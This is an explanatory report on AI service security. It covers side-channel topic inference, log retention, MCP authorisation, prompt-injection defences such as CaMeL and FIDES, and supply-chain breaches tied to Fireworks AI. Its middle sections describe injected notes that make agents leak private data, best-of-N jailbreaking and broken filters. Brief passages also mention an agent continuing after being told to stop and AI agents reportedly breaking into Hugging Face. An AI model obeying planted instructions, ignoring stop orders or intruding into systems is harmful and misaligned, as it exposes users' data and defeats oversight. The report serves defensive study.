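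The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish questions about money laundering from unrelated questions, and tested them on 28 models. They also estimated how well the attack would work if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the target topic. For many models, every conversation the classifier flagged was on the topic, and it found 5–20% of all conversations on the topic. A government could use such an attack to find some of the people who discuss a banned subject. The attacker has to choose the topic and collect examples in advance, and the attack doesn't recover the text of the conversations.

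OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral made a similar change. The researchers found that padding, grouping several words together and sending dummy packets each weakened the attack but did not fully stop it. The providers could add padding to existing services, but it disguises only packet size, and the researchers found that timing alone can still reveal a topic. Sending every answer in one fixed-size block at a fixed time would hide more, but users would have to wait and the provider would send a lot of useless data.

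### Why safety teams want to keep logs

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one works. A single version may look like an odd question. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. An honest administrator could ask either question.

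Logs also help the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent abuse involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to notice without knowing what normal use looks like. Logs can also help customers notice problems with agents, since an agent that keeps working after someone tells it to stop may do nothing suspicious in any single step.

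The first argument against keeping logs is that every extra copy can leak, and the customer can't inspect the provider's security. This affected some of Notion's customers when intruders breached Fireworks, one of Notion's suppliers. Banks, hospitals and law firms also have rules about who may see certain information, and those rules usually don't allow a safety reviewer at an AI company to see it. Adding another company that stores data can mean notifying clients and changing contracts. Anthropic acknowledged that its 30-day rule would be unpopular in a risk report that Channel Insider quotes.

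Supporters of retaining logs and supporters of confidentiality both have a good case, partly because they are worried about different people. Retention is most useful when the customer is dishonest or someone has stolen its account, while confidentiality matters most when the customer is honest and the risk is a breach, a lawsuit or a curious employee. When a request arrives, the provider often can't tell which of these situations applies.

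### Moving the log to the customer

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a compromise called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related conversations. The customer stores the text on its own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with a key that the customer controls. Automated systems examine the text, and OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation if it wants to appeal.

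Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards the next month, after consulting more than 100 customers. The system can also keep activity data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems check a rolling period of traffic and send warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 with zero retention until the new system was ready.

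"Zero retention" now means that the provider keeps no readable log, while the customer may have to keep one. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without storing some information. He thinks the burden of investigation has moved to the customer. A large bank with a security team can probably handle that, but a small company might store the log badly and end up less safe than if the provider had kept it.

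The arrangement is also weak against a dishonest customer. If the person planning the attack receives the warning, they can ignore it and refuse to share the text. OpenAI can still act on the alert's type and severity, but it has less evidence to distinguish an attack from legitimate security research. This lack of evidence could also hurt honest customers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details about how it would handle false alarms. In their announcements, neither company says how much misuse its system catches.

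OpenAI's November 2026 terms let it withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It can then store their content in encrypted logs that staff can't review unless the law requires it. Only to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead use an arrangement in which staff may read conversations that the classifiers flag. This gives OpenAI a way to deal with a suspicious customer, but it also means customers can't count on keeping zero retention.

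Under Anthropic's version of the arrangement, customers can't submit new requests to its batch processing system or run its hosted agents. A customer whose agent is built on these features would have to redesign it or keep it under ordinary retention.

Both companies added monitoring to services that customers already used. Anthropic's first attempt, the 30-day rule, conflicted with the way many of those customers worked. The later design modifies that rule and has a much more developed security architecture, specifying who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated systems may examine and when a person may look.

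## How does a tool server decide who may read through it?

A tool server gives an AI agent access to data that belongs to someone else, so the server has to determine whose data the agent may read. Most of the methods for this come from OAuth, the web standard that lets people connect one service to another without sharing a password. The agent presents a token, a string that represents the user's permission, and the server checks it before answering. Even if every check succeeds, the agent can still pass the data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

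### The parts of a connection

Suppose a user asks a desktop assistant what they decided about their kitchen, and the answer is in an online notes service. A small company runs a connector that lets assistants search those notes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The connection has five parts:

| Part | In the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The assistant application | Runs the model, keeps the conversation and asks the user for consent |
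| Client | A component inside the assistant | Communicates with one MCP server only |
| MCP server | The company's connector | Offers tools such as "search notes" and checks tokens |
| Authorisation server | The connector's login system, which another company may run | Asks the user for permission and issues tokens |
| Upstream service | The notes service | Stores the notes and has its own login system |

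The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) says that an MCP server shouldn't be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that the host must enforce these boundaries. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification states that MCP can't enforce its security principles itself. A host that doesn't enforce them can therefore exchange valid messages with every server and still let each one read more than it should.

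Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers run on the user's own computer. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, and specifies that local servers that exchange messages directly with the client should take their credentials from the environment, such as a variable that contains a password, so there is no consent page or token. This is reasonable because the server already runs with the user's privileges, and requiring a token wouldn't stop it from opening the user's files.

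A local server is most dangerous when the user installs it, because its author can run any command that the user could. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires applications with one-click installation to show the exact command and ask for approval before running it. It also recommends confining the server to a restricted environment, which probably helps more because few users can judge a long command.

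A remote server has to check every caller, because anyone on the internet can send it a request. The steps below follow the rules in force since 28 July 2026. They add little to OAuth. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes them as established practices that the protocol now applies more explicitly to agents.

### Discovery and registration

The assistant first contacts the connector without a token, and the connector rejects the request. The assistant then finds a document that lists the authorisation servers the connector accepts. It chooses one and downloads that server's settings, which include the addresses for logging in and obtaining a token.

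Each authorisation server has an identifying address, called its issuer. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to reject a server's settings unless they name the same issuer that the client used to find them. Without this check, a settings file on an attacker's website could name a legitimate server as its issuer, and a later check that relies on the issuer would compare the wrong issuers.

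A malicious connector can use these files to list an address inside the network where the client runs, and a client that requests it without checking may expose cloud credentials. Clients that run on servers therefore need protections such as blocking internal addresses. Discovery identifies the authorisation server that goes with a connector, but it doesn't show that the connector is honest.

The client then has to identify itself to an authorisation server that probably has no record of it. The Model Context Protocol blog points out that registering every client with every authorisation server in advance is impossible. The preferred method uses a web address as the client's ID. That address hosts a short file with the client's name and the return addresses to which the authorisation server may send the user after login.

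The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the authorisation server to confirm that the ID in the client's file matches the file's address and that the file lists the requested return address. These checks tie the client's name to a web domain and to particular return addresses. Without the second check, an attacker could use the client's name and have the user's login result sent to a different address.

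Desktop assistants weaken this protection because their return address is usually the user's own computer. The file can't prove which program on that computer is waiting for the reply. A malicious program could present the genuine assistant's ID, and the consent page would show the genuine assistant's name. The authorisation server must show the return address and should add a warning, but the warning helps only if the user understands it. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) similarly distinguishes identifying a client, which this method does, from authenticating the particular copy of the agent, which it does not.

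### Consent and the authorisation code

The client now opens the authorisation server's login page in the user's browser. The user logs in, sees which client is requesting access and to what, and approves or refuses. Approval ties a set of permissions, called scopes, to this user and this client. One scope might allow reading notes and another editing them.

The connector should list the scopes it needs when it first refuses the request. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope the connector advertises. Under the protocol, the advertised list should be minimal, but if a connector lists everything, a search for one note becomes a request for full access. The fallback exists because a general-purpose client often can't determine which scopes a task needs, so the decision is left to the user, who may not know either and may simply approve the request.

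Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes an option called Cross App Access, which moves authorisation from individual employees to their organisation. An administrator is better placed than an employee to judge a connector, but knows less about the particular task.

After approval, the authorisation server sends an authorisation code back through the browser. The client will exchange this code for a token. Other software might intercept the code on the way, so the client protects it with Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). Before opening the browser, the client generates a random secret, the verifier, and sends only its hash:

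challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

The hash is easy to compute from the verifier but infeasible to reverse. To redeem the code, the client has to reveal the verifier, and the authorisation server checks that it produces the same hash. This ties the code to the client that started the login. Without PKCE, someone who intercepted a desktop assistant's code could exchange it for a token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) tells clients to stop if the authorisation server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

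PKCE doesn't protect a code that the client itself sends to the wrong server. In a mix-up attack, an attacker runs one of the authorisation servers that the client uses, and tricks the client into sending that server a code that an honest server issued. The client sends the verifier along with the code, so the attacker has both.

To prevent this, the client records the issuer before login and compares it with the issuer named in the reply. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, this comparison became compulsory in July 2026 whenever the reply names an issuer. However, authorisation servers are advised, but not required, to include the name. If a server neither includes the name nor advertises that it does, the client continues without the check. The specification's maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later revision.

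### The token and the tool call

The client must name the connector as the token's intended recipient, both when it requests the login and when it exchanges the code. The authorisation server can then write this recipient, called the audience, into the token. The connector must reject any token meant for another server.

The check matters because several MCP servers may rely on the same authorisation server. Suppose the user has also connected a weather server run by a malicious operator. The operator receives a valid token for the weather server and tries it on the notes connector. A connector that only checked whether the token was genuine would accept it.

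This protection requires the authorisation server to support audiences, and not all servers do. If one doesn't, the connector must verify another way that the token was meant for it, or refuse the token. An operator may be tempted to skip the check to keep the product working, and users would not notice.

The client sends the token with every call to the search tool, and the connector must validate it before answering, which in principle provides complete mediation. However, the token works for whoever holds it. PKCE protects the authorisation code but not the token, so a thief who finds the token in the client's storage or in a server's log can make requests that look legitimate. Authorisation servers should therefore issue short-lived tokens.

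Even when a token is valid and has the right scope, the connector has to work out whose token it is and search only that person's notes. Model Context Protocol guidance lists relying on the token's scopes alone as a common mistake. The connector also has to check that a handle, which is a label the server gives the client so that it can continue earlier work, belongs to the user presenting it. Otherwise, anyone who guesses the handle may be able to read its owner's results.

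If the assistant later needs to edit a note, the connector rejects the request and identifies the missing scope, and the client asks for authorisation again. The client should request its earlier scopes along with the new one so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. Each added scope has a reason, but the token tends to become broader over a long task, which works against least privilege.

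### The second authorisation

The notes are stored in an upstream service. The connector acts as a client of that service and uses a separate token, which the service's own authorisation server issues. The connector must not forward the token that the assistant uses to access the connector.

If the connector forwarded the first token, the notes service might treat it as already validated. The service's logs could also show the wrong program as the source of the request, which would make a later investigation harder. A thief with a stolen token could also use the connector as a relay.

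Separate tokens don't protect the user from the connector. A connector that serves many people may hold upstream tokens for all of them, and an intruder who takes control of it can use every one. The narrow scope of the assistant's token doesn't limit the intruder, who doesn't need that token.

It is also less clear how the connector should carry a user's identity from the first authorisation to the second. *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, reports an open request for the protocol to support a standard token exchange, in which a server trades one token for another that lets it act on the user's behalf. According to the post, companies are currently improvising.

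The second authorisation can go wrong even when the notes service requires consent. Many connectors use one fixed ID with the upstream service, whichever assistant is calling. Once the user has approved that ID, the service may record the approval in a browser cookie and skip the consent page next time. An attacker can then register their own client with the connector and persuade the user to follow a link. Because of the cookie, the notes service grants access without asking the user again, and the connector passes that access to the attacker's client.

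The connector can prevent this by asking the user to approve each client separately before sending the user to the notes service. The protocol requires this, but the protection depends on the connector's developer implementing it. One of MCP's design principles is that servers should be extremely easy to build, which presumably attracts some developers who have never worked with OAuth. The US National Security Agency says in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that safe default behaviour has to come from rigorous implementation, clearer specifications and good validation tools.

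### What a correct token leaves open

Even if every check is implemented correctly, the token shows that the assistant may read the user's notes, but not that a particular search serves the user. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records consent once, and the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured.

If a search serves an outsider instead, the agent has become a confused deputy. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a directory holding the company's billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the file. The connector that passes access to an attacker's client is also a confused deputy.

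Hardy's remedy was to attach permissions to each request, so that the compiler would use the customer's permission for the customer's files and its own for the billing records. This is harder with an AI agent because its model receives the user's request, tool results and other people's words all as text, and has no dependable way to tell which of them carry authority. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines prompt injection as data that the agent was supposed only to read but follows as an instruction.

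For example, an attacker might share a note with the user that contains instructions for the assistant to find something private and send it to an outside address. If the assistant complies, it searches with the user's valid token and sends the result through the user's email connection. The requests to the notes connector and the email server both carry the right user, client and scope, so the attacker can read private data without authorisation or a credential.

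Keeping MCP servers apart doesn't prevent this, because the model reads results from one and writes requests to another. A hidden instruction can pass through the model from the notes connector to the email server even if the two never communicate directly. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) mentions a demonstration in which an attack on the Azure DevOps MCP server led an authorised review agent to leak data from a wiki. Adversa sells AI security, so it has an interest in publicising such attacks, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything unusual about the Azure DevOps server.

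Developers have tried to detect hidden instructions with filters or to train models to ignore them. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported breaking 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, with success rates above 90% for most. Filters may still stop careless attackers, but it is safer to assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person and to limit what can happen when it does.

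### Smaller permissions and human approval

Narrow permissions reduce what a misled agent can reach. If the agent's token covers only the notebook about the kitchen, a hidden instruction can't make it search the user's medical notes. Read-only access prevents the agent from changing or deleting anything, but it can still leak what it reads if it has another way to send data out.

Short-lived tokens help much less against hidden instructions than against theft. A thief may need time to find and use a stolen token, while an agent can follow a hidden instruction seconds after reading it. The agent can also legitimately renew its access.

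When permissions are narrower, users are interrupted more often to approve new ones. Model Context Protocol guidance lets servers ask for only the scope an operation needs or also include related scopes that are commonly used with it. It recommends including the related scopes to reduce repeated requests. This is a reasonable compromise for ordinary services, but anyone who misleads the agent can also use the extra scopes.

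Human approval can stop a leak that permissions allow if the user sees the recipient and the exact text being sent. A request to "use email" shows neither. Even with both, the user may not recognise that a harmless-looking line came from a private note. Approval works best for rare actions that are easy to judge, such as sending a document to a new address.

Asking the user for permission works badly when the agent asks constantly, because the user either stops reading the requests or stops using the agent. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining its programming agent to approved folders and network addresses cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. Fewer prompts are easier to read carefully, but the figure doesn't show whether people caught more attacks.

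### Separating reading from sending

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, warns against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Instructions hidden in the text could make such an agent leak the data, and removing any one of the three prevents this. A user could instead have one agent that reads private notes but can't send anything, and another that browses the web and sends messages but can't open the notes.

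The separation has to cover every way of sending data. An agent without email may still be able to send text from a note by putting it in the address of a web page it requests, or by writing it to a shared document that an attacker can read. An administrator therefore has to know what each tool can do, which may not be obvious from its name.

Many useful tasks require both reading and sending. If the user wants the assistant to send a summary of their notes to a builder, the summary has to get from the reading agent to the sending agent. The user can check it and copy it across by hand, but an automatic link between the agents may bring back the original problem.

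*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attack in which someone plants an instruction in a database. The agent that reads the database passes the text to an email agent, whose planning model treats it as a request from a colleague and sends private information to the attacker. Splitting one agent into two protects the data only if something also controls what the messages between them can trigger.

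### Tracking where data came from

Willison also proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which divides the agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools and can only return values. The quarantined model may follow a hidden instruction in a shared note, but it can't search the notes or send an email.

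The attacker may still be able to change a value. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the kitchen plans to the builder, whose address is in a shared note. The assistant follows fixed steps to find the address, find the plans and send them, so the attacker can't add another step. But the attacker can put a false address in the note, and the plans will go to the wrong person.

CaMeL, which researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds a second layer of protection. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works:

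1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as a tagged value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that examines the tags and decides whether to allow it.

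In the kitchen example, the address carries a tag showing that it came from a shared note, and the plans carry a tag showing who may read them. A policy can use these tags to block sending private plans to an address from an untrusted source, or require the user to approve that specific transfer first, so the decision no longer depends on a model detecting that something is wrong.

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers developed in the same year, also separates planning from reading and labels data. Both systems apply information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s. The strongest property such a system can aim for is noninterference, meaning that untrusted data can't affect protected actions at all. In its simplest form, for any trusted input *t* and any two untrusted inputs *u* and *u′*:

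protected actions(*t*, *u*) = protected actions(*t*, *u′*)

The same idea applies to secrets. Changing a secret must not change anything an outsider can see. Full noninterference would rule out many ordinary tasks, such as replying to whatever address an email came from. Practical systems therefore make exceptions, which attackers will try to exploit.

FIDES has a proof of noninterference for one agent loop, whichever tools the loop uses. As *The LLMbda Calculus* explains, its guarantee for secrets is deliberately weaker, because FIDES doesn't track secrets that leak through the agent's choices. For example, if an agent sends a harmless message only when a private note mentions an illness, the message's arrival reveals the illness even though its text contains nothing private.

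FIDES can also let a value pass a policy if it can take only a few forms, such as yes or no, because each such value can have only a limited effect. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but 128 of them could carry a 128-bit encryption key. The developers left this option off in their evaluation.

CaMeL checks its policies while the program is running, so it may reach a forbidden step after it has already carried out earlier ones. An agent could, for instance, cancel an appointment and then be blocked from booking the replacement. *CaMeLoT*, a 2026 successor, checks the plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal way of describing the order of events. It also covers liveness, the requirement that a task eventually gets done, which a system that blocked everything would not meet.

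### Security and lost usefulness

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, measures the trade-off between completing tasks and resisting attacks. It contains 97 tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, and 629 tests in which an attacker has planted instructions in the data. A defence needs to do well on both, because an agent could resist every attack by refusing every task.

Debenedetti and colleagues, who built CaMeL, reported that it solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence. The defence therefore reduced the number of tasks solved by about one-twelfth. That is a small reduction for an agent that handles bank transfers, though it may seem large to someone who only wants help with a shopping list. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that FIDES also did well on AgentDojo.

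The provable guarantee holds only if the interpreter works correctly and the policies describe what the user wants. It doesn't ensure that what the agent reads is true, so a hidden instruction can still make the quarantined model return a false summary. The user may then act on that summary even though no tool call has broken a policy.

The average also doesn't show which tasks become difficult. The privileged model has to write its program without reading the untrusted text, so it does poorly when that text determines what to do next. It can easily plan for "send this note to Ana" in advance, but not for "do the jobs listed in this note". The second request asks the agent to take instructions from data, which the defence is meant to prevent. A developer can ask the user to approve each job, but this makes the agent less useful.

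Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and the benchmark result doesn't include the maintenance work. Researchers can write policies for a benchmark whose tools they know, but a company may connect dozens of MCP servers and add more every month. Each policy has to be strict enough to stop an attacker without blocking legitimate work.

Developers can add token checks to an existing connector without changing how an assistant plans its work. Information-flow control requires more rebuilding, because the planning model must stop reading tool results directly. The MCP servers can mostly stay as they are, but they may not preserve the tags on the data. If the assistant saves private text in a shared document and reads it back later, the interpreter needs a record that the text was private. Otherwise it will treat the text as belonging to the document and apply the wrong policy.

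## How have unauthorised readers got in?

Most of the intruders described below used access that had been granted to others, such as a supplier, a contractor or one of the company's own programs. For each case, this section covers what the intruders read, whose access they used, which check was missing, what the company added afterwards, and whether it worked.

### Shared hosting platforms in 2024

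In 2024 the security company Wiz, which later found DeepSeek's open log database, published three attacks on platforms where customers run AI models on shared machines. The researchers began each attack as ordinary customers.

Some model files can contain code that runs when a computer opens the file. Researchers at Wiz uploaded one to Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and the platform ran it like any other model. From inside the platform, they requested credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies the credentials a machine needs for its own work. The service gave customers' programs the same credentials as the platform's own software. With these, the researchers could act as the machine and might have reached other customers' models.

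Replicate, a similar platform, put Wiz's program on the same internal network as one of its own components, which had an open connection to the queue of customers' requests. Wiz inserted commands into that connection. The queue accepted them because it relied on an earlier check of the connection, whereas complete mediation requires a check on every command. An attacker could have read other customers' prompts and altered their results.

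The third platform was AI Core, from the business-software company SAP. The platform's network rules exempted one of its own programs, so Wiz's researchers ran their code under that program's user ID. They then found cloud keys on a log server and shared storage that required no password. SAP fixed the first flaw in February 2024, but Wiz got past the fix within two weeks by using two other flaws. SAP finished the repairs in May.

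These platforms correctly identified Wiz as a customer but lacked a firm boundary between a customer's program and their own privileges, much like the Honeywell systems described in Anderson's 1972 report.

At the end of May 2024, Hugging Face announced that it suspected an unknown intruder had read some of the secrets stored in Spaces, its service for hosting small AI applications. These secrets include the keys that applications use to reach other services. Hugging Face revoked the access tokens it found among them, moved the secrets into a key management system and encouraged customers to use tokens with narrower permissions. It didn't explain how the intruder had got in, so outsiders can't tell whether it closed the route.

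In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached some internal datasets and service credentials.

### Fireworks AI's internal credentials

Fireworks AI runs and trains open models for other companies. To do this, it stores some of its customers' data and holds keys to storage that the customers control, so an intruder in its systems can also reach its customers' systems.

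The first October breach began with Fireworks' internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the company's first bulletin with its update a month later. At first, Fireworks said the intruder had read environment variables (settings a program reads when it starts) from jobs that evaluate models. Some of these variables contained customers' API keys and tokens. The company said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or live traffic.

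By 9 November, investigators had found that the intruder also reached account and billing information, as well as the secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights of a limited set of customers. The first bulletin may have honestly reported what Fireworks knew after three days, but a customer who relied on it might have replaced its keys without checking what was in its datasets.

"Incomplete" could mean that the models were partly trained or that the intruder obtained only some of their files. A late training checkpoint is nearly a finished model, but a model with missing layers may not run at all. The weights belonged to a few customers' projects, so this was a different kind of loss from the theft of a leading developer's main model.

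It is also unclear whose credentials the intruder used. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* attributes them to an employee, but Fireworks described them only as internal, which could include an account used by a program. A hardware security key can make an employee's stolen password useless, but it is less help for a program, which can't press a button to confirm each login. David notes that Fireworks hasn't said how the credentials were first compromised, so outsiders can't judge whether the company has fixed the original weakness.

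Fireworks says the group behind the breach wanted to sell access to language models, but Bot Mutiny says in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) that it couldn't check this attribution. In this practice, called LLMjacking, a thief uses a stolen key to run models or sells that use to others, and the key's owner gets the bill. Greig cites Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant, which saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day and up to $1 million in total at some organisations. For a group like this, a working key may be more useful than a file of weights, which needs expensive computers to run.

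### The hosting supplier

The second breach came on 24 October, when an intruder used Fireworks' cloud provider to reach its development machines and more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, cites an unnamed person who said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

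Fireworks depended on this host's security, however well it managed its own passwords. It also seems not to have strictly separated its development machines from customer data. If those machines had had access only to artificial data, the intruder could still have used their computing power but would have learned much less about customers.

杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, gives the fullest list of Fireworks' security measures. The company:

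- revoked and replaced credentials, removed excess privileges and made it harder to create unauthorised credentials;
- narrowed network access and isolated affected systems;
- tightened access to storage and analytics systems;
- strengthened its logs and monitoring.

Fireworks also stopped some customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, and moved some training jobs to an environment with extra network and storage protection. The list dates from 9 November, so Fireworks may have taken some of these steps only after the second breach.

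The first group of measures addresses stolen credentials but does little against an intruder who comes through the host. Network isolation and stricter storage access are more relevant. If Fireworks made those changes before 24 October, they either didn't cover the development machines or weren't strong enough. If it made them afterwards, the route through the host had stayed open during the 18 days it spent dealing with stolen credentials.

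Another possibility is that the intruder used something from the first breach to attack the host, though there is no public evidence of this. If that happened, replacing credentials more quickly might have prevented the second breach. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks linked a criminal group to the first breach but didn't say who was responsible for the second.

Whichever is true, the measures came only after customers depended on the service. The bigger problem on 24 October seems to have been their scope. A security architecture would have listed the host among the parties able to reach Fireworks' machines and stated which data those machines could hold. It could have limited what the intruder found, though it wouldn't have protected the host itself.

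According to 杨, Fireworks noticed the second intrusion the same day. The company said it had seen no further successful attack on its customer-facing systems after 25 October, a period of about two weeks by the time of the update. Customers were still dealing with the consequences of what the intruders had taken.

### Uber's alerts

Uber had built a separate cloud storage environment for Fireworks' work. On 7 October, an intruder used Fireworks' credentials to copy images of driving licences from it, along with the names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers that software had extracted.

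This was the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials and started containing it. At least one route to a customer's data therefore still worked after containment began. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection.

The intruder at Uber used valid credentials and data flows that the breach at Fireworks had opened up, and no alert went off. Uber's own cloud security team oversaw the environment and had alerts switched on, according to the Uber legal notice quoted in ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. Least privilege did limit the damage, because the credentials gave no access to Uber's other systems.

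David advises companies to restrict the networks from which a supplier can use its keys. This works against a thief who uses a stolen key from another network, but it may not have helped Uber, because the intruder's requests may have come from Fireworks' own systems. A daily cap on the number of images would have applied wherever the requests came from. However, a supplier that processes licences in bulk may need a high cap.

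Uber's alerts failed because they didn't cover the misuse of access that Uber had deliberately granted. Uber created the environment for this supplier, and nothing in its notice suggests that it added the alerts late.

Press accounts differ on the scale mainly because the figures kept growing. Early reports gave a total of 7,870 people across three states. ITPro counted at least 16,236 from a different group of states, and UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers* later said 149,346 people had been notified. Inc. Russia dates the start of the whole affair to 23 October, more than two weeks after Uber's loss.

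### From a read-only key to Cursor's marketplace

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies used to share data. Although the key was read-only, an intruder who obtained it ended up distributing malicious software to Cursor's users.

Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* summarises Cursor's account of the attack. The intruder got into a storage area that held traces (step-by-step records) of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025. The traces came from users who hadn't turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps their data out of training. Some contained working credentials, which the intruder used to enter online services that Cursor's staff used. There the intruder found old code, support records and more credentials.

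Cursor's monitoring detected the activity. The company revoked Fireworks' key, replaced the credentials it knew about and shut down some internal services. But according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the intruder already had another credential that let them publish to Cursor's marketplace, where users download extensions for the program.

On 29 October the intruder used it to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor as saying that the copies went "directly on the cache", the store of files from which the marketplace serves downloads. Any checks Cursor ran on extensions before caching them would therefore have missed these copies. Users' editors might have rejected the copies if they had also checked Anthropic's signature on each one.

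The altered Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours and may have reached up to 5,000 users. It collected details of the user's computer and tried to install a key that would let the attacker log in remotely. According to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, Cursor believes a crucial step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights.

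Cursor removed the copies, took the marketplace offline and rebuilt it. It also moved its model traffic away from Fireworks, and last detected and blocked malicious activity on 1 November. The first round of credential replacements had failed because it left one important credential working. To be confident that it has cancelled the right credentials, a company needs a complete list of them and what each can open.

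The exposed traces came from less than 0.05% of Cursor's users, and the exposed credentials affected less than 0.01% of its customers. That was enough because one working credential can open a system that serves everyone. Filtering secrets out before saving the traces, deleting traces sooner or making the credentials expire could each have stopped the intrusion at its first step.

### Notion's chat transcripts

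Notion used Fireworks to run open models that answered users' requests, and to classify past conversations for Insights, a feature that showed organisations how their staff used AI. The intruder took chat transcripts connected with Insights.

杨 reports that Fireworks said its live model service retains no data by default and that it had no evidence of prompts or answers leaking from the service. That can be true even though the transcripts leaked, because classifying old conversations requires sending them to Fireworks again, and a promise not to store live requests doesn't cover files that a customer supplies for another job.

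UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that on 2 November, Fireworks told Notion about unauthorised access that seemed to affect only artificial test data. Notion still disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted its files there. Three days later, Fireworks warned that the intruder might have real customer records, and by 8 November the companies knew which ones.

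Cutting the connection in response to an incomplete warning was a sensible precaution, but it came after the theft. How long Fireworks took to warn Notion depends on which breach exposed the transcripts. UA.News' account points to the misuse of internal credentials, which Fireworks discovered 27 days before the warning. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, citing TechCrunch, points to the hosting supplier, which would make the delay nine days. David says no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

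*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the leak affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and that most of the transcripts couldn't be matched to a customer. Most lacked users' names, workspace identifiers and the results of tool calls. Removing these details before sending the files seems to have reduced the harm, though it couldn't remove everything users had typed. The intruder could have read any password a user had pasted in, and even if Notion deleted its copy, the password would still work until the user changed it with the service that issued it.

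### Using Claude Mythos Preview without its weights

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum were also using it. One of them reportedly had access to Anthropic's systems through work for a contractor, and the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of earlier ones. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment.

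If that account is correct, the system accepted the contractor's access as valid but didn't properly check whether that person was allowed to use this particular model. A hard-to-guess address does not replace that check, especially when the developer names its models predictably.

The forum members could send prompts and read the answers, but they didn't get the model's weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut off their access, which it couldn't have done if they had stolen a copy of the model. A victim of LLMjacking can likewise end the theft by cancelling the key, but can't recover the money.

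Unauthorised use of a model can be serious even if nobody steals the weights. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it, and finding a flaw in someone's software requires only the model's answers. Protecting the weights perfectly would not have stopped these users, because they came through a service designed to let people outside Anthropic use the model. Suppliers' environments need the same restrictions on who can use which model as the developer's own service.

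### The missing controls compared

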